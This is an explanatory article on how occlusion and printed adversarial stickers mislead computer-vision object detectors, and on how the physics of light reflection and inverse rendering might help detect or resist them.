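# Using the physics of light reflection to make object detectors robust to occlusion and adversarial stickers

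## Why hidden parts and printed stickers mislead object detectors

An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots rely on detectors to find the things around them. Most detectors learn from large collections of labelled photographs, and their training includes no explicit account of how a photograph forms. When light falls on a surface, the surface reflects part of it, and the camera records the reflected light that reaches it. This process follows known physical laws, and the resulting image depends on the object's shape, its surface and the lighting.

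Knowledge of those laws might help detectors with two long-standing problems, occlusion and adversarial stickers. Occlusion occurs when something between the camera and an object hides part of the object, as when a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs. An adversarial sticker, also called a physical adversarial patch, is a printed pattern designed to make a detector miss or misclassify the object it is placed on. Both cover part of the object and change the light that reaches the camera from that part. An occluder removes evidence by chance, while a sticker also adds evidence that an opponent chose to mislead the network.

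### What a detector reports and how researchers score it

For an image $x$, a detector returns a set of triples $(B_n, Y_n, c_n)$, which give the coordinates of a box, a class, and a confidence between 0 and 1. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2, an early member of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of fast detectors, produces them. The network lays a 19 × 19 grid over the image and predicts five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 candidates. Each candidate has a probability that it contains any object and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression then removes boxes that largely duplicate a better-scoring one. An object therefore vanishes from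 the output when every candidate that covers it falls below the threshold, so an attacker can hide a stop sign without making it look like something else.

Researchers judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an IoU of 0.5. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU passes a chosen limit. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision–recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with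 mobility aids, defines AP50 and AP75 as AP at IoU limits of 0.5 and 0.75. It also reports mAP separately for unoccluded, partly occluded and fully occluded objects, which a single overall score does not show.

Attack success rate has more than one meaning. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks, define it as

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

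where $M$ is a score such as mAP or mean recall, with and without the attack. If recall falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the success rate is 50%. Other studies count the share of video frames in which the detector missed the object, or the share of trials. A percentage from one study does not translate directly into a percentage from another.

### When evidence goes missing

*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) contains a controlled test of occlusion, though for a network that estimates which way an object faces rather than for a detector. A black rectangle inside each object's true bounding box grew in steps from nothing to 80% of the box. The share of estimates within 30° of the correct orientation fell from 79.8% with no rectangle to 74.8% at about 40% coverage and 70.8% at 50%. It then dropped sharply, to 44.0% at 70% coverage and 20.4% at 80%, as the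 rectangle hid most of what made the object recognisable.

A detector's confidence can stay high when much of an object is hidden, so it is not a reliable warning of occlusion. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three models that search a cluttered scene for a named object. Under heavy occlusion, the share of confident detections that landed on the target fell to near zero for all three. The correlation between confidence and visibility was 0.45 for OWLv2, 0.25 for SAM 3 and 0.00 for Grounding DINO, which stayed confident while its box was in the wrong place. Grounding DINO located objects poorly in these scenes even when the target was in full view. Its best box then had an average overlap of only 0.32 with the true one, because it tended to enclose the whole cluster of objects. None of the three models found the hidden target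 reliably, and a confidence threshold would have caught only some of the errors.

### When an opponent chooses the evidence

The same formula describes an occluder and a sticker. Let $x$ be the original image, $p$ a pattern, and $M$ a mask that equals 1 at the covered pixels and 0 everywhere else. The altered image is

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the original survives; inside it the pattern takes over. If a lorry drives past, $p$ is whatever the side of the lorry looks like. In an attack, someone has searched for a $p$ that does particular damage to the detector's output. Pasting $p$ into the image file produces a digital patch. A printed sticker has to pass through a printer, the light of the scene and a camera, so the pixels inside the mask hold only an approximation of the design.

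A sticker hides part of an object as well as misleading the detector, so a fair test compares it with a harmless covering of the same size. Without this control, researchers can mistake plain occlusion for a successful attack. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) used a patch of random noise as the control. When they varied the size of their printed patches, they counted a result as adversarial only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the adversarial pattern. A patch 7 cm square lowered the confidence for a bottle from 0.67 to almost zero. At 16 cm, the patch hid so much of the bottle that the comparison no longer worked, and they recorded no value.

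A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Here, the attacker controls the surface of an object but has no access to the camera, the image file or the detector's training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A sticker is an evasion attack, which changes the input but not the trained model. The attacker may know the network's internals (a white-box attack) or only its outputs (a black-box attack). An attacker who also knows the defence can design the sticker to get past it. This is called an adaptive attack.

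Attackers also have different goals, such as hiding an object, giving it a false label, shifting its box, or making the detector report something that is not there. A small pilot in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) produced several of these outcomes with one printed design. Without the patch, YOLOv5 detected a bottle with confidence above 0.90. With the patch, it reported a chair (0.59) from the front and a TV monitor (0.35) at a slight angle. On two other bottles, it kept the right class but drew the wrong box, once with a confidence of 0.81. Four conditions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show how a patch differs from chance occlusion, which would seldom make a detector report a bottle as a chair.

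### From stop signs to pedestrians

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published some of the first experiments showing that printed stickers could defeat a detector. They fixed two rectangular stickers to a real stop sign, one near the top and one near the bottom, and filmed the sign while approaching it from 30 feet. They designed the pattern to mislead YOLO v2, then ran the same kind of test on Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them.

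| Frames with no stop sign reported | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The success rate fell outdoors, and fell further on a detector that the attackers had not designed for. A poster covering the whole sign did better outdoors, with success rates of 72.5% for YOLO v2 and 40.2% for Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for an unmodified sign filmed the same way, so the detectors might have missed the sign in some frames even without the stickers. The researchers also tried stickers meant to make a detector report stop signs on a bare wall or cupboard, which worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

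By their account, the attack failed in poor light, at long range and at sharp angles because the camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. The misleading evidence was in the fine surface detail, while the sign's coarse features still supported the right answer.

A driving system can still register a sign that its detector misses in most frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks on commercial systems and found that these systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could trigger that memory. The 2018 figures are for a detector on its own, so they are weak evidence of whether a car would have stopped.

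Newer detectors remain vulnerable to adversarial patches. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) pasted patches onto people in INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs. They treated each detector's output on the clean images as the truth, so the score without a patch was 100% by definition. With the patch, mAP fell to 6.95% for YOLOv9, 7.42% for YOLOv8 and 28.40% for Faster R-CNN. An earlier attack, AdvPatch, reduced it to 15.78%, 16.24% and 39.41% on the same detectors. These results are for digital patches, each trained on the detector it attacked, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Yan and colleagues also had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 cm square, and they report high success rates over 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The greatest distance was 1.5 m, much closer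 than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film.

Lian and colleagues found more modest effects when they tested 23 published attacks against 48 detectors on images from a driving simulator, which let them hold weather, viewpoint and distance constant. Most attacks on person detection had success rates below 20%, while some on vehicle detection exceeded 70%. Recent detectors were generally harder to defeat. The benchmark predates the 2026 pedestrian patch and many of its attacks targeted older networks, so it cannot refute the new result, but it does show how much an attack's reported strength can depend on the conditions of the original test.

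### Why the same sticker works in one light and fails in another

The scene and the camera alter a printed pattern before it reaches the detector. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) lists the lens, the image sensor's processing, distance, angle and illumination as sources of distortion. Distance removes detail, and viewing the pattern at an angle compresses it. Lighting is harder to simulate than either, and Schack and colleagues studied it most closely.

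One study used a fixed indoor scene with a few household objects and a picture of a person, adversarial patches printed on ordinary paper, and a programmable lamp that changed the colour and brightness of the light. A "global" patch suppresses detections across the scene when placed beside the objects, while a "local" patch has to overlap its target. The researchers tried to reproduce each lighting change digitally, and trained a small neural network to find the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation settings that matched best.

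The digital imitation did not match the real scene. In one coloured light, with the global patch present, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 0.40 in the real scene but only 0.14 in the imitation. The patch was thus much weaker under a real lamp than in the imitation, a discrepancy that Schack and colleagues put at about 64%. Over the full range of lamp colours, the real patch lost its effect at hues between 200° and 300° on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. The digital patch's effect showed only slight disturbances, and at different hues.

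The way materials reflect light may explain this result. A coloured lamp changes some colours in a scene more than others, because each patch of ink reflects its own fraction of the incoming light in each colour (its albedo). Under a blue lamp, a red area turns nearly black while a blue one stays bright. An image editor that rotates hues shifts them all by the same amount. Schack and colleagues point to such interactions between light and material, but they also suggest that the detector's training photographs, which were mostly yellow and green, may have played a part. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

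With the camera's exposure fixed, strong light overexposed the image and the global patch stopped working, while dimming the light made little difference. The local patch mostly worked better in brighter light. With it in place, the detector's confidence in the pictured person fell from 0.625 at 4 lux to 0.009 at 61 lux, but its confidence in a tennis racket rose from 0.06 at 10 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. The global patch still worked when tilted about 40° towards or away from the camera, but failed when rotated more than 20° in the plane of the image. These results come from one room and two older YOLO versions, so the exact limits will not carry over to other settings.

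Later tests outside that room also showed that the effect is unstable. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), patches on cut-out figures behaved erratically and tended to weaken with distance, with imaging losses and ambient light given as possible causes. Unpatched figures were also harder to detect from further away, so distance reduced the performance of both the patch and the detector. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) filmed printed patches from the air and found that they lowered the detector's scores by amounts that varied with the vehicle and the lighting. *AdvScene* (2026) describes this variation as a central difficulty for physical attacks and says that evaluation of such attacks remains limited. The instability does little to protect a detector, since a sticker that fails in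 one kind of light may work in another.

### Where knowledge of reflection can enter

A prior is knowledge that a model receives rather than learns from its training data. A reflection prior is knowledge of this kind about how light reflects. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to combine knowledge with learning, requires prior knowledge to exist beforehand, come from a source separate from the data, and enter the system explicitly. The survey divides machine learning into four components: the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm, and the finished model. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes how knowledge can enter at each. For a detector, it is convenient to treat the set of functions and the learning algorithm together, which leaves three places where knowledge can enter.

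Developers can add rendered images to the training data, computed from the physics of light, that show the same object under many light sources and behind many obstacles. The detector's design stays the same. In *Incorporating physics into data-driven computer vision*, Kadambi, de Melo and colleagues warn of a gap between simulated and real images. Schack and colleagues measured a small instance of this gap under coloured light.

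Developers can build the physics of reflection into the network's structure or into its loss, the quantity that training reduces. For the loss, they can add a term that grows when the network's estimates of surface and lighting contradict the image. Kadambi and colleagues recommend combining physics with data when the physical model is informative but inexact, and they include object recognition in degraded visual conditions among the suitable tasks.

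One approach is to run the detector as usual, then check whether its output is plausible given the image. Kadambi and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who reappears further away than anyone could have walked. They consider such flagging inferior to better training, and compare it to noting an accident after it has happened. That comparison is a little harsh, because the check runs before the car acts on the detection. A more serious problem is that a check that examines only the reported boxes can't catch a sticker that makes the detector miss an object, because there is no box to examine.

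## How light reflects off a shaped object

Using reflection to make a detector more robust requires a rule that predicts a pixel's brightness from the surface and the light, whether the rule is applied in the training images, the network or a later check. The simplest is Lambert's law, published by Johann Heinrich Lambert in 1760, which describes matte materials such as chalk, plain paper and unglazed clay.

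### Matte surfaces

A matte surface scatters light evenly, so a point on it looks equally bright from every side. Its brightness depends on how squarely it faces the light. A beam one metre wide covers one metre of a surface that faces it. If the surface turns 60° away, the same beam spreads over two metres, and each part receives half as much light. In general, turning the surface by an angle $\theta$ multiplies the light it receives per unit area by $\cos\theta$. The surface then reflects a fraction of that light, its albedo $\rho$. The brightness is

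$$I = \rho \, L \, \max(0,\ \mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{s})$$

where $L$ is the intensity of the light, $\mathbf{n}$ is the surface normal and $\mathbf{s}$ is the direction towards the light. Both vectors have length 1, so their product $\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{s}$ equals $\cos\theta$. The maximum sets the brightness to zero where the surface faces away from the light. In a colour image the formula applies to red, green and blue separately, each with its own albedo and intensity.

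An upright matte cylinder with an albedo of 0.6, lit from the direction of the camera by a distant light of intensity 1, has a brightness of 0.60 along the middle strip, which faces the light. At 30° around the curve, the brightness is 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52. At 60° it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and at the visible edge it reaches zero. The paint is the same everywhere, so the change in brightness comes entirely from shading. A flat board with the same paint, facing the light, would have a uniform brightness of 0.60. This difference in shading makes it possible to infer shape from an image.

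### Highlights, shadows and bounced light

If someone varnishes the cylinder, a bright vertical line appears on it. This is specular reflection, in which light bounces off the surface once, as from a mirror. The highlight appears where the surface normal points halfway between the light and the camera, so it moves when the camera moves. In plastic and paint, the highlight usually keeps the colour of the lamp, while diffuse light scatters many times inside the material and takes on its colour.

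Shi, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Non-Lambertian Object Intrinsics across ShapeNet Categories*, write the image as

$$I = A \times S + R$$

where $A$ is albedo, $S$ is shading and $R$ is the specular part. Methods for intrinsic decomposition, the separation of an image into albedo and shading, traditionally leave out $R$. On a shiny car, such a method has to treat the reflected sky as either pale paint or a change in shape. Correcting the colour afterwards may not help, because a highlight can be so bright that the pixel keeps no trace of the paint underneath.

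In *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999) distinguish attached shadows, where the surface turns away from the light, from cast shadows, where another part of the surface blocks the light. Lambert's law accounts only for attached shadows. In an earlier version of the paper, Belhumeur and colleagues point out that on a smooth surface, brightness fades continuously into an attached shadow but changes abruptly at the edge of a cast shadow. The edge of a cast shadow can therefore look like a boundary between two paints.

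Light also reaches a surface by bouncing off other surfaces. A white wall beside a red car turns slightly pink, and the inside of a cup is brighter than direct light alone would make it. The brightness of one point therefore depends on the shape and colour of everything around it, so it is hard to compute accurately even when the whole scene is known. In *Stanford-ORB*, a benchmark of inverse rendering, Kuang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give light bouncing inside a shiny metal pitcher as an example of what rendering software still struggles to reproduce.

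### Describing any material

Most materials are neither perfectly matte nor perfect mirrors. The bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) describes all of them in one form. For light arriving from direction $\omega_i$ and leaving in direction $\omega_o$, Chen, Nobuhara and Nishino (2020), in *Invertible Neural BRDF for Object Inverse Rendering*, define it as

$$f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o) = \frac{dL_r(\omega_o)}{L_i(\omega_i)\cos\theta_i \, d\omega_i}$$

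The bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) is the light reflected towards the viewer divided by the light that falls on the surface from a small patch of directions. It depends on four numbers, two angles for the incoming direction and two for the viewing direction. Three are enough for a material that looks the same when rotated in its own plane, unlike brushed metal. The brightness of a point is the BRDF times the incoming light times the cosine of the angle between that light and the surface normal, added up over all directions from which light arrives. For a matte surface the BRDF is constant, and with a single distant lamp the sum reduces to Lambert's law.

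A physically possible BRDF must keep the same value when the incoming and outgoing directions are swapped (Helmholtz reciprocity), and it must not let the surface reflect more energy than it receives. Simple formulas from early computer graphics, such as the Phong model, are fast but fit real materials poorly. The Torrance–Sparrow and Cook–Torrance models treat a surface as many microscopic facets and capture more effects, though Chen and colleagues note that they are accurate only for certain types of material. They instead use a neural network that learns the range of real BRDFs from measurements.

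A BRDF records how much light a material reflects but not why it has its colour. The Kubelka–Munk model, which Paul Kubelka and Franz Munk published in 1931, connects the colour of a paint to its ingredients. It treats the light inside a paint layer as two streams, one heading down and one heading back up. At each depth, pigment absorbs some of the light and scatters some from one stream into the other. For a layer thick enough to hide what lies beneath, the albedo depends only on the ratio $q$ of absorption to scattering:

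$$q = \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{2\rho}$$

In the Kubelka-Munk model, an albedo of 0.6 corresponds to an absorption-to-scattering ratio of 0.13. Doubling the absorption lowers the albedo to 0.49 rather than halving it to 0.3, because much of the light escapes before it reaches the extra pigment. Absorption varies with wavelength, which gives the paint its colour. The basic model assumes a uniform layer and diffuse light, and it ignores gloss. Researchers have used the model to derive colour-invariant network layers, whose output changes little with the lighting.

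### One image, many explanations

These formulas are used to calculate an image from a known scene. Inverse rendering estimates the shape, surface and lighting from the image, and this problem has no unique answer. A brightness of 0.30 could come from the cylinder's pale paint (albedo 0.6) turned 60° from the light, from darker paint (albedo 0.3) facing the light, or from the pale paint facing a lamp half as strong. Each pixel of a greyscale image supplies one number, but the surface behind it has an unknown albedo and two unknown angles, and the lighting adds more unknowns.

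The vision scientists Edward Adelson and Alex Pentland compared the problem to reproducing a picture in a workshop. A painter could paint it on a flat canvas, a sculptor could bend a uniform sheet until its shading matched, and a lighting designer could project it with lamps. All three would produce the same image.

Belhumeur and colleagues proved that one family of these alternatives survives even when the lighting changes. Let $f(x,y)$ be the depth of a matte surface at each point of the image. The surface

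$$\bar f(x,y) = \lambda f(x,y) + \mu x + \nu y, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

is a flattened or stretched copy of the original, possibly with a tilt. For every arrangement of distant lights on the original, there is an arrangement on the copy that gives an identical image, provided the albedo changes in a matching way. They named this the bas-relief ambiguity, after the shallow carvings that look fully rounded from the front.

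If a ridge with a flat top and sloping sides is flattened to half its height, its sides become less steep, which would alter their shading. Slightly darker paint on the sides and a lower, stronger lamp cancel this change and restore the original image exactly.

| | Original ridge | Ridge flattened by half |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the sides | 45° | 27° |
| Albedo of the top | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Albedo of the sides | 0.60 | 0.47 |
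| Angle between light and camera direction | 27° | 45° |
| Intensity of the light | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Brightness of the side towards the light | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Brightness of the top | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Brightness of the side away from the light | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The same change of lighting also keeps attached and cast shadows in place, whatever the material. Taking more photographs from the same position under different unknown lights therefore doesn't help. The proof assumes that the lights are far away and that the lines of sight are parallel, which is nearly true for a small or distant object.

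A small camera movement does not reveal an object's true depth either. Belhumeur and colleagues rendered a face at its true depth, a flattened version and a stretched one, and turned them by 5°, 7° and 3.5° respectively. The three images were nearly identical. A side view reveals the difference. Shading can also reveal it in very low reliefs, about a tenth of the true depth, if the carver has not adjusted the albedo. Otherwise, a viewer in a fixed position needs some knowledge of the shape, the albedo or the light to determine the depth.

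An object detector may not need to resolve this ambiguity. A car that seems 20% shallower than it is can still be recognised as a car, and Belhumeur and colleagues suggest that many machine-vision systems do not need to determine exact depth. However, a plausibility check that measures shape from shading must allow for the ambiguity, so that it does not reject an object for a difference in depth that the image cannot determine.

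### Nine numbers for the lighting

Shading is much simpler once the shape and albedo are known. Light can arrive from any direction in any amount, so describing it completely takes infinitely many numbers. But each point on a matte surface adds up light from half of all directions, which blurs out most of the detail in the lighting. For example, a small lamp and a somewhat larger one in the same place produce almost the same shading.

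Lambert's law itself shows how few numbers remain. Write $c$ for $\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{s}$. The sharp corner in $\max(0,c)$, where the surface turns away from the light, is the only complicated part, and a smooth curve fits it closely:

$$\max(0,c) \approx \frac{3}{32} + \frac{c}{2} + \frac{15\,c^2}{32}$$

This curve captures 99.2% of the squared brightness, averaged over all directions. For the cylinder, it gives 0.64, 0.53 and 0.28 instead of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.30. Since $c = n_x s_x + n_y s_y + n_z s_z$, expanding $c^2$ produces six products of the normal's components, such as $n_x^2$ and $n_x n_y$. These six products, the three components and a constant make ten quantities. One is redundant because $n_x^2 + n_y^2 + n_z^2 = 1$, which leaves nine.

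These nine quantities depend only on the surface. Multiplying them by the albedo gives nine basis images of the object, and the lighting, whether from one lamp, several lamps or a whole sky, only determines how much of each to add. According to *Nine Points of Light*, a study of face recognition under variable lighting, Basri and Jacobs established this result with spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent on a sphere of sine waves on a line. Exactly nine of these harmonics have degree less than three. An image of 10,000 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and all images of the object from one viewpoint lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace.

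In practice, fewer than nine basis images can be enough. Ramamoorthi, in *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability*, cites experiments in which images of largely diffuse objects lay very close to a five-dimensional space. One reason is that a camera sees only the side of the object facing it, where some of the nine basis images look much alike.

The result holds for a matte, convex object seen from a fixed viewpoint under distant lights. A convex object has no hollows or protrusions, so it can't cast shadows or reflect light onto itself. Cast shadows raise the number of dimensions somewhat, though *Nine Points of Light* reports that the number stays fairly low. Mirror-like surfaces are a more serious exception because their highlights preserve fine detail in the lighting that a matte surface blurs.

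The result constrains an image tightly only when the albedo is known. A method that can choose a different albedo for every pixel can reproduce any picture on any shape under any light, as the painter in the workshop does. To be useful on an unfamiliar object, the method needs assumptions about which albedos are likely.

### Choosing the most likely explanation

Barron and Malik (2020), in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, describe a method, first developed in the early 2010s, that makes such expectations explicit. Their method takes one image of a single object, already cut out from its background, and looks for the most likely combination of shape $Z$, lighting $L$ and albedo $A$ that reproduces the image exactly. Taking logarithms turns the product of albedo and shading into a sum, so the albedo is whatever remains after subtracting the shading:

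$$\log A = \log I - \log S(Z,L)$$

The method then minimises a total cost

$$g(A) + f(Z) + h(L)$$

in which each term is larger for less likely albedos, shapes and lights. It starts from a flat surface under even white light and adjusts the shape and lighting together, at coarse and fine scales at once, until the cost stops falling.

The albedo term has three parts, which favour large areas of constant colour with occasional sharp boundaries, a small palette across the whole object, and common colours such as white, grey, green and brown over neon pink or absolute black. The shape term favours surfaces whose curvature rarely changes, so a sphere or a plane gets a small penalty and a crumpled sheet gets a large one. It also favours surfaces that face the camera, which counters the bas-relief ambiguity, and penalises surfaces that don't curve away from the camera at the object's outline. Nine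 numbers describe the lighting, or 27 in colour, and the lighting term compares them with the lighting in the training images.

For the cylinder, these priors favour a uniformly painted curved surface over a flat board with a painted gradient. Slow changes in brightness are attributed to shape, and sharp edges or changes in colour to paint. This is usually right, but the same priors would also wrongly favour a curved surface for a photograph of a cylinder printed on flat paper.

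Barron and Malik tuned the method on ten small objects and tested it on ten others. Their overall score combines the errors in shape, surface normals, shading, albedo and lighting. On greyscale images taken in a laboratory it was 0.100, compared with 0.184 for the best rival. On colour images with natural lighting it was 0.047, compared with 0.107. The score hides a weakness in shape, however, which is clearer in the average error of the surface normals, converted here to degrees:

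| Test images | Outline only | Full method | Full method with true lighting supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, laboratory light | 24.0° | 30.6° | 28.3° |
| Colour, laboratory light | 24.0° | 22.4° | 21.5° |
| Colour, natural light | 24.4° | 23.2° | 11.2° |

A version given only the object's outline estimated surface normals about as well as the full method, and did better on greyscale images. Barron and Malik's explanation is that absolute shape is hard to recover from shading and that a smooth, featureless guess is rarely far wrong. Removing the outline prior from the full method raised its error on naturally lit images from 23.2° to 40.3°. This is a concern for partly hidden objects, because the edge of an occluder is not the object's own outline.

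Knowing the light helped greatly only in the naturally lit images. With a single white lamp, all surfaces at the same angle to it look equally bright. When light of different colours arrives from different directions, each orientation tends to have its own colour. Some of the improvement may be artificial, because Barron and Malik rendered the naturally lit images of the laboratory objects with their own lighting model, so these images contained no highlights or cast shadows.

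Barron and Malik also ran the method on ordinary photographs from a phone and the internet, after cutting out each object by hand. The true shapes and albedos were unknown, so they judged the results by eye. The albedo and shading often looked convincing, but the shape and surface normals were often "somewhat wrong", which showed when they rotated the reconstructed objects. The most common error in albedo was to attribute an object's main colour to the light. In two pictures of faces, the method treated skin colour as coloured lighting on a paler surface. They suspect this error came from the training data, which contained many white objects and much colourful light.

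The method ignores specular reflection, cast shadows and light bounced between surfaces, and it is designed for a single unobstructed object. It was also slow, taking one to five minutes to process a greyscale image of one or two megapixels on a 2011 laptop and about twice as long for a colour image. Barron and Malik expected that recognising an object's category first would improve the results by allowing more specific priors.

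### How accurate inverse rendering is on real objects

Networks can learn from rendered images what Barron and Malik specified by hand. Shi and colleagues trained one to estimate albedo, shading and highlights separately, using about 2.4 million images rendered from 24,932 computer models of cars, chairs and other objects under 98 recorded lighting environments. Each method did better on the materials and lighting it was built for. On rendered test images, many of them of shiny objects, the network's mean squared error in albedo was 0.0083, compared with 0.0211 for Barron and Malik's method. On the matte laboratory objects, the network's error was 0.0468, or 0.0278 after further training on similar images, compared with 0.0147 for Barron and Malik's method.

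Chen and colleagues note that even when an object's exact shape is known, the effects of surface and light can still be confused in both colour and sharpness. A blurred reflection, for example, may come from a dull surface under a sharply defined light or a polished surface under a cloudy sky. Their method, which assumes a known shape, also relies on priors for both surface and light.

*Stanford-ORB* measures performance on real objects outside the laboratory. Kuang and colleagues photographed 14 everyday objects, from matte to mirror-like, each in three of seven indoor and outdoor settings. They scanned the shapes in 3D and recorded the lighting with a chrome ball. They score surface normals by cosine distance, which is 0 for a perfect match. If this distance is one minus the cosine of the angular error, each angle below is the error that would produce the corresponding score if it were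 the same across the whole object.

| Method | Images used | Cosine distance | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron and Malik | 1 | 0.59 | 66° |
| SI-SVBRDF, a network trained on indoor scenes | 1 | 0.29 | 45° |
| NVDiffRec | 60 | 0.06 | 20° |
| NVDiffRecMC | 60 | 0.04 | 16° |

With 60 views of a motionless object, the two NVDiffRec methods recovered the surface well. NVDiffRecMC, the stronger of the two, also simulates how light travels around the object. Kuang and colleagues tested the recovered materials by predicting how each object would look in a different setting, given the true lighting there. The best method scored 31.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.6% of the full brightness range. The same software reached 32.3 decibels, or 2.4%, when given the scanned shape and materials measured in a light box. These scores are somewhat generous because the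 benchmark first rescales each colour channel of the prediction to match the real photograph, so a method is not penalised for making an object uniformly too dark or too red.

A detector usually has one frame of a moving scene, so the single-image results are the relevant ones. Neither of the two single-image methods in the table was accurate enough on these objects for a system to treat the estimated surface normals as measurements. Both methods date from 2020 or earlier, so the benchmark's 2023 results don't show how much newer ones have improved.

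## What an occluder and a sticker change in the reflected light

The mask formula for altered images treats a lorry hiding half of a parked car the same way as a printed pattern stuck on the car's door. Physically, though, each changes a different combination of albedo, surface normal, gloss and lighting.

### Four ways to cover part of an object

Where an occluder, such as a lorry, hides part of a car, the camera records the lorry's surface instead, with its own albedo, orientation and gloss. Because the lorry is in a different place, it may also catch different light or cast a shadow on the car.

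A thin sticker on a door changes the albedo and perhaps the gloss. It follows the door's curve, so the surface normals stay the same, and so does the light falling on it. A flat board held in front of the door can carry the same print, but its surface normal is the same everywhere. A digital patch is added directly to the image, so its brightness need not match any material or light source in the scene.

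| Covering | Albedo | Surface normal | Gloss | Lighting | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occluder | Changes | Changes | Changes | May change | Jump in depth |
| Thin sticker | Changes | Same | May change | Same | Change of albedo |
| Flat board in front | Changes | Becomes constant | May change | May change | Jump in depth |
| Digital patch | No physical value | No physical value | No physical value | No physical value | Change of pixel values only |

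The last column follows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who traced edges in images to changes in reflectance, illumination, surface normal or depth. Pu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *RINDNet*, trained a network to distinguish these four kinds of edge, using 500 photographs in which annotators had labeled each edge with its cause. Under their rules, contours inside a painting count as reflectance edges even when they look like the outlines of solid objects, because the canvas has no step in depth. The outline of a sticker is a reflectance edge for the same reason.

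Depth edges are harder to tell from reflectance edges at a distance. On faraway buildings, the annotators marked the borders between windows and walls as reflectance edges because the step in depth was tiny compared with the distance to the camera. The edge of a board held a few centimetres in front of a car 30 metres away would probably be just as hard to tell from the edge of a sticker.

### A sticker on the cylinder

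Suppose someone wraps a matte sticker with an albedo of 0.2 around part of the matte cylinder, which has an albedo of 0.6 and is again lit from the direction of the camera. Each point on the sticker faces the same way as the bare surface directly above it, so the two can be compared.

| | Middle | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cylinder | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sticker, albedo 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
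| Sticker divided by cylinder | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Digital patch, constant brightness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Patch divided by cylinder | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Albedo a sticker would need to match the patch | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The sticker is always a third as bright as the cylinder because the light and the angle cancel:

$$\frac{I_{\text{sticker}}}{I_{\text{cylinder}}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{sticker}}\, L \cos\theta}{\rho_{\text{cylinder}}\, L \cos\theta} = \frac{0.2}{0.6}$$

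Dimming or moving the lamp leaves the ratio at a third wherever the lamp still reaches the surface. A stripe of dark paint applied in the factory would give the same numbers. The sticker obeys Lambert's law as closely as any other matte surface does, so a test of that law would not detect it.

No uniform sticker on this cylinder could produce the digital patch, because a real sticker would need ink that grows paler towards the cylinder's side to look the same in this light. Beyond about 78°, the ink's albedo would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

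However, the mismatch does not prove that a patch is digital. A flat board with an albedo of 0.2, facing the lamp, also has a brightness of 0.20 everywhere, so the ratios cannot distinguish it from a digital patch. An attacker who edits the file can remove the mismatch by multiplying the patch by the cylinder's shading, which gives 0.20, 0.17 and 0.10. Conversely, a real sticker printed with paler ink towards the sides can have constant brightness under this one lamp. Adversarial patterns also contain many small areas of different colours, so a check must separate brightness changes caused by the ink from those caused by shading. The separation can be ambiguous in a single image, because different combinations of shape and albedo can produce the same brightness.

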